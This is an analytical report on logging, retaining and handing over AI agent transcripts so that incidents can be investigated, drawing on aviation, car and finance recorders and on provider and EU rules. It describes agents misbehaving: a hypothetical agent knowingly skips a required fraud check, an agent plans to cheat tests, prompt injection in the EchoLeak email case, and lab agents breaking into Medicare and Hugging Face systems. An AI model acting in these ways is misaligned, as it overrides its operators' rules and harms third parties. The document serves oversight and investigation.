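The jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash and awarded $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the company's share of the damages to about $243 million. Tesla contested the verdict. The case concerned the car's design and warnings, so the award was not a separate finding that Tesla had concealed evidence.

The trigger had also worked in this case, but it moved the most useful copy to the manufacturer. Ordinary event data recorders are easier for outsiders to read. Under US law, the car's owner or lessee owns the recorder's data, and Part 563 requires manufacturers to make a download tool commercially available. No comparable rule guaranteed the plaintiffs a tool for reading Autopilot's more detailed data. An operator whose agent runs on a supplier's servers could be in the same position.

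### Finance keeps everything

A financial regulator often cannot specify in advance which event should trigger a recording. In spoofing, for example, a trader places orders intending to cancel them, as in the Coscia case discussed later. Each order can look ordinary by itself, and the pattern may emerge only months afterwards. So the law requires firms to keep whole categories of records from the start.

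In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers and dealers to keep many business communications for three years and certain core records for six. For decades, firms that stored these records electronically had to use write-once storage, which prevents anyone from changing or erasing a record until its retention period ends. Since 2023, they have also been allowed to use ordinary storage if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, identifies who made it where applicable, and allows the original to be re-created.

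The choice between write-once storage and an audit trail matters for agent transcripts because they may contain personal data that a company has to delete. Write-once storage makes deletion difficult. An audit trail allows corrections but must preserve the original for the required period, so it helps more with editing than with erasure.

The EU's main law on investment services, MiFID II, also requires firms to record telephone calls and electronic messages that relate to client orders or to trading on their own account, even if no deal follows. Firms must warn clients about the recording, give them copies on request, and keep the recordings for five years, or seven if the regulator asks.

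Investigators also need to put records from different firms in order, so regulators limit how far clocks may drift. In the US, the clocks that time-stamp electronic orders must generally stay within 50 milliseconds of NIST's atomic clock. The technical standard that accompanied MiFID II gave high-frequency traders a limit of 100 microseconds and allowed one second for trades agreed by voice. Part 563 is far looser, since a reading labelled as one second before a crash may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the impact and the impact itself. That precision would be enough to order a payment and a manager's message ten minutes apart, but useless for agents that exchange many messages a second.

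Even a firm required to keep every record can capture only what passes through channels it controls. In September 2022, the SEC announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 Wall Street firms whose staff had discussed business on personal phones and messaging apps without preserving the messages. Similarly, an agent with shell access could run a program that sends messages without passing them through the scaffold. The transcript would show that the program started but might not show what it sent.

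| | Aviation | Cars (US event data recorder) | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is captured | Flight measurements and cockpit sound | Speed, pedals, restraints; no sound or video | Orders, trades, messages and, in the EU, relevant calls |
| What triggers saving | Loss of power, or a person stopping the loop | Sudden change in speed, or a restraint firing | Nothing; firms save from the start |
| How long it is kept | Latest 25 hours under the new voice rules, then overwritten | Airbag events locked; others may be overwritten | Commonly three or six years in the US; five to seven for EU calls |
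| Who holds it | Owner or operator, then investigators | Owner or lessee of the car | The firm |
| What it may be used for | Mainly prevention; other uses restricted | Safety research without identifying people; otherwise with the owner's consent or an order | Supervision, enforcement and disputes |

For the purchasing agent, the financial model is the better starting point because the harmful run looks like all the others. A trigger would still be useful for saving details too bulky to keep for every invoice.

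Finance regulation also partly addresses the problem of custody. Rule 17a-4 requires a firm with electronic records to name a senior executive or an outside party who can access those records and commits to providing them to regulators if the firm does not. Such an outside party could have helped in the Cruise and Tesla cases, but only if it had known which file to ask for.

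## What must be recorded to reconstruct what an agent did?

Anyone who asks a company for an agent's records needs to know what those records could contain. Roboticists drew up lists of possible contents years before companies let language models carry out tasks such as paying invoices.

### The ethical black box

*The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder to continuously log its sensor readings and relevant internal states. The recorder is called "ethical" because it would be unethical not to have one, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020). *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) expected a log of a robot's ethical reasoning to show investigators "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". That may be realistic for a robot with a separate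 module of ethical rules whose states an engineer can read. A language model has no such module, so investigators need other evidence of why it acted.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, by Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), later proposed a draft standard. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so recording cannot affect what the robot does. Each entry must contain the time and a checksum, but almost everything else is optional, including camera frames and a field for the robot's decision and the reason for it.

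The same research programme then tested the idea by staging accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a warehouse scene that volunteers acted out in February 2024, with a worker, "Paul", wearing a powered exoskeleton. Two investigators who had not seen the scene interviewed everyone and read the log. Paul had dropped a box on his own face, and the log showed every reading falling to zero, which meant that the exoskeleton had lost power, as the organisers had planned. Paul had also been in a scuffle with a colleague, who said that Paul had pushed him on purpose. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at that moment, which suggested that Paul was innocent. But a fault had stopped the recorder from capturing data from the sensors that detect the wearer's muscle activity, so the investigators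 could not be confident.

This was one staged case, and a real inquiry would have had more people and more time. Still, the log was easily enough to settle a mechanical question but not one about a deliberate act, because the missing data was the closest to what Paul had been trying to do. For a software agent, the nearest equivalent to that data is the chain of thought.

### Which field tests which cause

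Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and list which causes each kind of information can help to test. The table condenses their list and applies it to the purchasing agent.

| Field | Kind of cause it tests | What it could show in the purchasing case |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | System | Whether the call-back rule was there, and its wording |
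| User prompts | Contextual | Whether anyone told the agent to skip the call |
| Outside content | Contextual | Whether the email contained planted text |
| Scaffold logs and change history | System | Whether a filter failed or an update changed something |
| Chain of thought | All three | How the agent described the rule before paying |
| Tool calls and other outputs | All three | What the agent did |
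| Times and identifiers | All three | The order of events, and which run they belong to |
| Model version and sampling settings | All three, mainly through reruns | Whether the same agent would pay again |
| Tool versions, access, state and errors | Contextual | Whether the call-back tool was working |

The middle column lists what each field shows most directly. An investigator who suspects a cognitive error also needs the inputs, because showing that an agent misread a rule requires the text of the rule.

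The system prompt belongs in the record because the operator can change it at any time without the user's knowledge. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change to the system prompt. A user's copy of one of these conversations would have included Grok's answer but not the changed prompt that caused it.

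Separate files of the system prompt, the emails and the user's messages may not show exactly what the model received at each step, because the scaffold can shorten a long email or drop early instructions from a long run to make room. If the scaffold had dropped the call-back rule by the time the agent paid, the agent acted without the rule in its input, rather than misreading it or knowingly ignoring it. TRACE, a research tool that Hagar (2026) presents in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, therefore saves the complete input to every model call.

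That input may include memories, which are notes saved from earlier sessions. Hagar ran 3,000 trials in which models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections from fixed search results. A short memory that the user preferred a certain publisher raised that publisher's chance of appearing among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A stored note that a supplier "always checks out" could similarly affect a payment, but would not appear in that day's emails or instructions.

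Investigators also have to notice what did not happen. Winfield and Winkle's framework uses why-because analysis, which links events into a chain of causes and includes "unevents", things that should have happened but didn't. To recognise the missing call-back as an unevent, an investigator needs the rule and the list of tools the agent had, because an agent with no way to request a call could not have followed the rule. The record should also include the written tool descriptions that the scaffold usually gives the model, because Ezell and colleagues warn that an attacker can hide instructions in them.

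For each action, a good record separates what the model proposed from what the software did. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives each event eight fields. One holds the proposed tool call, another the command that actually ran, and a third its effects. Two more cover the steps between the proposal and the command. They record the verdict of any automatic policy check and the details of any human approval, including the prompt shown to the approver. If a clerk in the purchasing case had clicked "approve" on a screen that read "Pay invoice 1182?" and didn't mention the new account, the click would be weak evidence of what the clerk had agreed to. The remaining three fields identify the material the agent drew on, the code that was running and any agent that had delegated the task.

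Ezell and colleagues also want developers to record the state of a tool before, during and after the agent uses it. For the purchasing agent, the important state is the supplier's file. If a fraudster had already put the new account on file, the agent would have seen no change and had no reason to ask for a call. Someone who opened the file three weeks later might find that staff had since corrected it.

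Recording the model's version and sampling settings is mainly useful for running the agent again. One such setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. The model's name may not be enough to identify the version, because a provider can change the model behind that name, as Hagar notes.

### What outsiders could not learn about EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues studied EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot, as outsiders without access to many of these fields. They could infer that Copilot's scaffold had failed to catch the malicious email and to stop confidential data from leaving, but they could not say where the defences had gone wrong because the scaffold's design was not public. They knew that the instructions arrived by email, but had little information about what sort of email would work. They also could not tell whether Copilot had recognised the hidden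 commands.

Besides activity logs and reasoning traces, they asked for the change history of Copilot's defences, including the patch. Without that history, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the patch removed the weakness or only blocked the emails already known to exploit it.

### A record of the purchasing run

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a format called the Agent Execution Record. It opens with an "envelope", written once, which contains what set off the run, the versions of the agent, model and prompt, and the chain of people and systems that gave the agent its authority. A list of steps follows. A short record of the purchasing run on the same plan might look like this:

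| Time | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02:10 | Run | Number 1182-A; started by an accounts clerk; no parent run |
| | Versions | Exact model version; temperature 0.7; scaffold 4.1 |
| | System prompt | Includes: "If an existing supplier's bank details change, request a call to the number on file before paying." |
| | Tools and permissions | Read mail; look up supplier; request call; pay up to 50,000 euros |
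| | Memories | None |
| 09:02:10 | User prompt | "Please process this morning's invoices by noon." |
| 09:02:14 | Email, full source | Invoice for 48,000 euros; new account ending 9032; no hidden text |
| 09:02:19 | Supplier file | Account ending 4417; telephone number; last edited two years ago |
| 09:02:24 | Chain of thought | "The account has changed, so the policy requires a call. That could take until this afternoon. The invoice looks normal, so I will pay now." |
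| 09:02:25 | Proposed tool call | Pay 48,000 euros to account ending 9032 |
| 09:02:25 | Policy check | Under the spending limit: allowed; no approval requested |
| 09:02:27 | Result | Payment confirmed; supplier file unchanged |

The user prompt and the empty memory field show that the user did not tell the agent to skip the call, provided that they contain everything the user sent. The clerk asked for the work by noon, which added time pressure but did not give the agent permission to skip the call.

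The full source of the email shows that it contained no planted text. A screenshot could not show this, because white text on a white background is invisible in an image. An investigator would also have to check the supplier file and the tool descriptions, since the agent read those too. The old account number in the supplier file shows that nobody had changed the number beforehand.

Only the chain of thought separates the last two explanations. Here the agent states the rule correctly and pays anyway, which counts against a misreading. If it had written "The call-back rule is for new suppliers, and this one is already on file", misreading would be the leading explanation, although every other row would be the same. Without that row, both explanations remain open. (Both readings assume that the written reasoning reflects what led to the payment, which a later section questions.)

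The software checked the amount but never compared the account with the one on file. That omission is a system factor behind all four explanations, and the policy check is not evidence for any one of them over the others.

### Should the chain of thought be kept?

Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers (the companies that put agents to use) to keep reasoning traces and make them available to investigators. They cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat by skipping the tests its code was supposed to pass. They accept that written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced an action, but they still count it among the few fields investigators can use to test for all three groups of causes.

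Bindschaedler and colleagues record the action the model proposed but deliberately leave out the reasoning behind it. They argue that reasoning traces vary between providers and model versions and raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may prohibit customers from logging them.

The first two reasons are weaker than the third. Variation makes reasoning hard to compare across models, but an investigator studying one incident needs to read only one text, which doesn't change once it is saved. The privacy concern is real, but it applies equally to the emails an agent reads. The Agent Flight Recorder can already encrypt each event under a separate key, so that an operator can disclose three events out of a thousand, and the same encryption could protect reasoning. A deployer has no technical way around a contractual ban.

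Many deployers never receive the raw reasoning. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought from users and developers. These deployers can log a summary if the provider supplies one, but an investigator would have to ask the provider for the original.

Vispute and Kadam propose an alternative that does not depend on raw reasoning. At each step, the agent fills in fields for its intent, what it concluded from the result, and how that changes its plan. They argue that nobody can reliably reconstruct this information later. In their example, an agent investigating a database failure checks whether one component is accepting connections. The tool call would be identical whether the agent was working through every layer in turn or following an error message that pointed to that component.

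Vispute and Kadam concede that these fields are self-reports, and that an agent may rationalise or fill them with plausible but empty text. They compare them to doctors' case notes, which are also self-reported and still useful. The comparison is only partly fair, because an investigator can question a doctor about a note and check the answer against colleagues' memories. To check the agent's account of its actions, Vispute and Kadam have separate programs record the tool calls, shell commands and file changes, and another program compare these records with the account. They describe an agent that reported a search in the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn. This check can expose a false account of an action, but it cannot confirm the agent's stated reason for it.

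Missing reasoning can also be inferred afterwards. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a tool called Watson that reconstructs candidate reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. They note that this reasoning is inferred and does not come from the original agent. In the purchasing case, Watson would work from the same rows that fit both a misreading and a deliberate skip.

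On balance, deployers should keep the chain of thought wherever they receive it and may lawfully log it. The record should state whether the text is raw reasoning, a summary or the agent's answers on a form. If there is no chain of thought, the record should say why, since a blank field could mean that the provider withheld the reasoning or that someone deleted it.

### Tying the records together

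Even complete records are of limited use if the agent's transcript and a payment service's log share no identifier. The simplest way to link them is for the scaffold to attach a run identifier to everything the agent does, including its requests to outside services.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the records software produces about its own operation, already has much of what this requires. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a link to the "parent" operation that set it off. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define spans for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, requires every span in an agent's session to carry the same conversation identifier so its software can group them. OpenTelemetry still marks its agent conventions "Development",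 which means they may change.

Parent links are most useful when one agent delegates to another. Suppose the purchasing agent asked a second agent to check the supplier, and that agent replied "supplier verified". The purchasing agent's transcript would appear to show a completed check. The investigator could follow the parent link to the second agent's run and might find that "verified" meant only that the company existed. Bindschaedler and colleagues would also record how much authority the first agent passed on. They recommend a signed token if the agents belong to different organisations, so that neither side can later dispute it.

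Existing logs are weak at recording who authorised an agent's actions. TinyFish's company newsletter *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* argues that OpenTelemetry's fields identify which software ran but not who authorised it or under what limits. Wang and colleagues find a similar problem in research systems, where most logging methods cover individual model and tool calls well but less consistently record links between agents, the permissions behind an action, and reasoning.

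Links also save time. In tests on artificial workloads, Bindschaedler and colleagues compared querying their structured records with searching plain text. For delegation, every result of the structured query was relevant, compared with about one in 13 from the text search. They were testing their own system on questions its fields were built to answer, so the gap could be smaller elsewhere.

Timestamps put linked records in order only if the clocks agree. The draft standard for robots therefore requires each entry to include both the robot's own time and the recorder's, so an investigator can measure the difference. Ordering is harder for agents because they can make several tool calls at once. If the purchasing agent had requested the supplier's file and sent the payment at the same moment, the file might have arrived first, but the agent would have decided to pay before reading it. The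 Agent Flight Recorder numbers its events and can label calls that ran together, so that nobody mistakes the order in which results arrived for cause and effect.

### When to record in more detail

An operator may not want to keep everything at full detail. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that the text of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), most of it irrelevant to any one failure. Prompts and responses also often contain personal data, as OpenObserve, another monitoring company, explains, so software following OpenTelemetry's conventions records their text only if the operator turns this on. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* treats the list of available tools the same way. With the default settings, the purchasing company might know which model ran and for how long, but not have the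 email or the call-back rule.

Triggers offer a compromise. Ezell and colleagues suggest something close to this when they propose longer storage for agents that help with financial decisions or can use accounts to make purchases. An operator could apply the same principle within a run and let certain events raise the level of detail:

- **A payment**, especially to a new account, could save the full inputs, the chain of thought, and the state of the supplier's file before and after.
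- **A denied permission** could save everything on both sides of the refusal, since an investigator would want to know whether the agent stopped or looked for another way in.
- **An alert from a classifier**, a program that flags suspicious text or actions, could save the flagged material together with the classifier's version and score.

The operator has to record every run in full, keep it for a while, and discard the detail only if no trigger fires, as a car's recorder does. A recording that began when the trigger fired would miss the events leading up to it. In the sample run, the agent read the email 11 seconds before it proposed the payment, and the call-back rule had been in its input since the beginning.

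In the purchasing case, only the payment trigger would have fired. The agent had permission to pay, and the email contained nothing for a classifier to flag.

The recorder also needs an alarm for when it fails to capture data. After the staged warehouse accident, the investigators recommended that the exoskeleton warn its user when the muscle sensors fail. An agent's operator could set a similar warning for when a run reaches a payment and an expected field in the record is empty, and have the scaffold hold the payment until someone has checked the record.

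## How long are transcripts kept, and what makes them be kept longer?

The record of the purchasing run is useful only if it still exists when the supplier notices the missing money. The manufacturer that operates the agent and the provider of the agent's model may each hold a copy. The manufacturer can choose how long to keep its copy, subject to the statutory minimums covered in the next section. The provider keeps its copy according to its own terms, and usually deletes a business customer's data after a month or two.

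### What providers keep for their customers

A company that builds its own agent normally reaches the model through an API, which lets one program call another. OpenAI keeps API prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default, in logs used to catch misuse. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* also gives 30 days for its API, and Google's *Abuse monitoring* gives 55 days for the Gemini API. Consumer chats follow different rules because users want a history they can return to. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, both companies keep a chat until the user deletes it, then remove it from their systems within 30 days.

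The table gives the published terms in 2026. The last two rows come from Google's rules for its cloud customers.

| Service | Ordinary content | Longer periods |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | If the law requires it, or to protect the service or others from harm |
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | For security or legal obligations |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Flagged content up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years |
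| Claude consumer plans | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | As for the API; also up to 5 years in de-identified form if the user allows training |
| Gemini API | 55 days | Not specified |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Not logged for misuse checks | Flagged prompts up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, the most capable Anthropic and OpenAI models | Up to 30 days | Not specified |

Flagging can greatly extend how long a transcript is kept. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the text for two years. Anthropic's older *Data input controls and audit* gave 90 days for suspect prompts from business customers. But these classifiers are meant to detect people misusing the model, so they would probably not flag a manufacturer's agent for paying an ordinary-looking invoice, even if the payment seriously broke the manufacturer's own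 policy.

Parts of an agent's record can disappear before the rest. In OpenAI's business workspaces, some files not saved to the library can expire after 48 hours, so an invoice could be gone while the conversation about it remains. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, removing deleted agent chats and their screenshots can take up to 90 days. The page also warns that the logs businesses can export for compliance include the conversation but omit the agent's individual actions and chain of thought. A company that relied on that export would have no record of the steps between the user's request and the agent's closing message.

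### Zero data retention

Some customers, such as banks and law firms, have confidentiality duties that make it hard to let a provider store their prompts. Under zero data retention, the provider processes a request without storing the prompt or the response. OpenAI offers this to customers it approves, but some of its services, including one for agents, store data until the customer deletes it. OpenAI also keeps images that its scanner identifies as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them. With written notice, it can withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models to investigate or prevent severe risks, and it may then keep whatever its classifiers flag. Data that an agent sends to an outside tool is subject to that tool's terms.

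In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention by default for its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors on every platform. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a prompt hoping one will get past the safeguards. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many companies declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule, and that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs an AI benchmark, would not expose its private test questions to the model.

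OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presented an alternative in August. Software scans stored requests for patterns of misuse, but the records stay on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under keys that the customer controls. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, but its staff cannot read the content, even when it has been flagged. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar scheme soon afterwards that keeps the data in the customer's cloud account. Until that scheme is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention.

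Both schemes protect customers' secrets, but they can deprive an investigator of a second copy. If the provider has a readable record, an investigator can compare it with the one the operator hands over. Otherwise the operator may hold the only transcript, and it may also be the company under investigation, as Cruise was. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that neither provider has addressed whether someone suing the AI company could reach logs on a customer's servers. (The next section covers the US Justice Department's view of zero retention.)

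### How late two companies' breaches came to light

These customer terms do not cover laboratories' own training and testing runs, where several of the 2026 breaches happened.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* says the review followed the revelation that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too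 long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts".

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the usual count of the whole delay, 84 days. That count runs from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email. The delay was 83 days if both dates are American or both are Australian.

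On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests involved dated back to April, so the earliest breach was 91 to 120 days old when the public learned of it. Anthropic must have found it somewhat sooner.

The table applies three of the customer periods, and a longer one of 180 days, to these runs. It assumes that nobody extended them.

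| Retention period | Medicare run deleted on | When OpenAI had found the breach (12 August) | When OpenAI told Australia (10 September) | Anthropic's earliest breach, at disclosure (30 July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 19 July | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| 55 days | 13 August | Kept, with a day to spare | Lost | Lost |
| 90 days | 17 September | Kept | Kept, with a week to spare | Lost |
| 180 days | 16 December | Kept | Kept | Kept |

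Even the 90-day period would have left only one day's margin in the Medicare case. Australia's signals intelligence agency first contacted OpenAI about the breach on 16 September, and a 90-day record would have expired on 17 September.

OpenAI evidently keeps at least some of its own runs for much longer. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company was reviewing tests going back to November 2025, more than ten months earlier.

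Delays like these probably understate how long incidents go undetected. A company can find an old breach in its archive only if the records still exist, so breaches whose records were gone before anyone searched are not counted.

A late warning can also leave the victim without its own evidence. On 18 September, the Medicare agency was still reviewing its logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI had reported, which required logs three months old. If the agency had kept logs for only 60 days, those from the breach would have lasted until 18 August. A warning on 12 August would have arrived in time, but by 10 September the agency would have had only OpenAI's account.

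### A short default with extensions

An operator can keep transcripts for different lengths of time by using tiered retention. Every run's transcript has a fairly short default retention period, which certain events extend automatically. A legal hold suspends deletion until an inquiry or lawsuit is over.

The manufacturer might keep the text of every run for 180 days, or for two years if the run paid into a changed bank account. Suppose the agent paid the fraudster on 2 March. The real supplier gives customers 30 days to pay and doesn't chase the money until 16 April. By then the provider's 30-day copy has been gone for two weeks, but the manufacturer still has its own. When the supplier complains, the manufacturer should place a hold on the transcript, the original email, the supplier file's history and the payment log. It should write to the payment service and the bank the same day, because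 their deletion schedules are still running.

Storage cost is a weak argument against keeping text for 180 days. A million runs a day at 200 kB each would produce 200 GB a day, or 36 TB in total. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, that would cost about $720 a month. Adding 50 MB of screen capture to each run would raise the total to about 9 PB and the cost to about $180,000 a month. Saving the complete input to every model call also takes more space, because each input repeats most of the previous one. A run of 50 steps might need about 25 times as much space unless the software stores repeated passages only once.

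Reviewing an archive can cost far more than storing it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 PB of data. At the price assumed above, storing that data for a month would cost no more than two days of the review.

### Legal holds and the New York Times order

In US federal civil cases, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone files one. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party should have preserved but lost because it did not take reasonable steps. If nobody can restore or replace the records, the court can order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. It can also tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable, but only if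 the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A routine deletion schedule is therefore much riskier once a party can foresee a dispute. In the purchasing case, the duty would probably begin with the supplier's complaint.

The best-known hold on AI records came from a copyright case that The New York Times brought against OpenAI in December 2023 over the use of its articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had erased. The newspaper suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around its paywall would be especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected, because it had never stored their data.

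OpenAI objected that the order overrode its privacy promises to users who had no part in the dispute. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection in June. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but the data it had already preserved remained available for use in the lawsuit. In November, Judge Wang ordered the company to produce a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that more than 99.99 per cent of them had nothing to do with the case, but Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

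The preservation order suspended deletion for hundreds of millions of people. This saved evidence that routine deletion would have destroyed, but it could not recover anything already deleted by 13 May. A hold on the purchasing company could be far narrower, because the parties could identify the relevant runs by supplier, date and run identifier.

### The case for deleting

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes deletion the norm. Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5, a company may keep data in a form that identifies people only as long as its purpose requires. The article sets no number of days, so an operator must be able to explain why it needs 180 days when 30 might be enough. The possibility that an agent did harm could justify keeping anything forever, and a data protection authority would be right to resist that argument. An operator could more easily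 defend a period based on how long past incidents took to come to light.

Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions that include legal obligations and legal claims. Those exceptions apply much more clearly to a legal hold than to an archive kept as a precaution. Agents also make the right harder to use. Suppliers' staff whose emails are in the purchasing agent's transcripts have no chat history to delete, and may not know that an agent read their messages. To erase one person's data on request, the operator would have to search millions of transcripts for that person's details.

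Companies also have a security reason to delete transcripts, because a large archive attracts thieves. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian breaches beside the Medicare one. In 2022, a breach at the health insurer Medibank exposed personal and health claims data on about 9.7 million current and former customers. A 2024 attack on the prescription service MediSecure exposed data on 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration. Agent transcripts could be more revealing than a customer database, since a single run may bring together private emails, contracts and passwords. Courts can also demand data that a company has not deleted, as happened with ChatGPT users' conversations in 2025.

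This is a strong argument against keeping every transcript for years. It is weaker against keeping them for six months, because the operator's mail and accounting systems often hold much of the same personal data for longer. Transcripts still add some risk because they gather that data in one place.

### What the privacy remedies cost an investigator

Redaction removes personal details and keeps the rest. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) describes a model that finds details such as names and bank account numbers so that users can remove them. In the purchasing case, the account numbers are the evidence. If the software replaced both the old and new numbers with "[account]", the transcript would no longer show that the number had changed. Consistent labels such as "account A" and "account B" would preserve the difference, and a separately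 stored key could restore the numbers for an investigator. Redaction also changes the text the agent read, so rerunning the agent on the redacted version would be a less reliable test.

Sealed storage keeps the whole record but restricts who can open it. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations it retains from its most capable models. A few approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after a conversation is flagged, and each access goes into a log the reviewers cannot change. An investigator loses little if the keys are available quickly. But anyone who controls the only keys can make the record unreadable by destroying them, so an outside party should hold a set. Sealing also hinders searches for unnoticed incidents unless software is allowed to scan the contents. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* cautions customers that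 scanning software has to unlock the data, even if no employee can read it.

Keeping only flagged runs protects the privacy of the most people but leaves investigators with the least evidence. Google Cloud does something close to this for most of Google's own models, and customers with a master agreement are by default exempt from logging even after a flag. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of past runs, which it could not have done if it had kept only those that looked suspicious at the time.

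An investigator also needs ordinary runs for comparison. Suppose the purchasing agent had come across 40 changed bank accounts before the fraud and had asked for a call each time. A simple misreading of the policy would then be a much less likely explanation for the payment. If the company had kept only the flagged run, nobody could make that comparison.

For an agent that can spend money, the best compromise is probably to keep the text of every run in sealed storage for about six months. Staff who only need to debug the agent can use redacted copies. The operator can delete screen captures after a few weeks, and should keep a run longer only if an event has extended its retention period or a legal hold applies. Six months is a judgement based on breaches at two companies that were searching their own archives. A hospital whose agent reads patients' files could reasonably choose a shorter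 period.

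## What does the law require to be kept and handed over?

Neither the EU nor the United States requires every company running an agent to keep its transcripts. The EU's AI Act will require logs from certain kinds of AI system, and three American states have passed laws requiring developers to report certain serious incidents. Otherwise, investigators mostly rely on older powers such as subpoenas, which can get them only what a company has kept.

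### Logs under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging rules apply only to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and deciding who gets public benefits. The second covers AI that forms part of a product already subject to EU safety rules, such as a medical device.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and let both the developer and the deployer monitor how the system performs. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that the law prescribes no format or fields for these purposes. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show the start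 and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result.

A bank's agent that screens loan applications would therefore need a log, but Article 12 does not settle whether the log must include the chain of thought or the full input to each model call. The developer could argue that a list of tool calls and errors serves every purpose in the article. In the purchasing case, such a list fits all four explanations of the payment, so it can't show which one is correct.

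Technical standards may fill this gap. A European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging and human oversight, and an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, covers AI system logging. Neither was finished in April 2026, according to Help Net Security. The European draft could matter more in law, because the Act presumes that a developer complies if it follows a European standard that the Commission has formally recognised. A standards committee may therefore have more influence than the legislators did over whether an agent's reasoning should be logged.

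Article 19 requires the system's developer to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Each duty covers only logs under that company's control, so a deployer whose supplier holds the logs might argue that it has nothing to keep. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the minimum.

Six months can be too short a time to keep a log. Suppose the loan agent turns down an applicant on 10 January 2028, and the bank deletes the log on 10 July. In August she learns that the bank refuses almost everyone from her neighbourhood. The Act also requires the bank to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, so she could argue that it should have kept hers for longer, but the log would still be gone even if she won.

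National authorities can obtain a system's logs from its developer by making a reasoned request under Article 21. They can also see the system's documentation and training data and, in limited circumstances, its source code. A company that breaks the logging rules can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For giving the authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the maximum is 7.5 million euros or 1 per cent.

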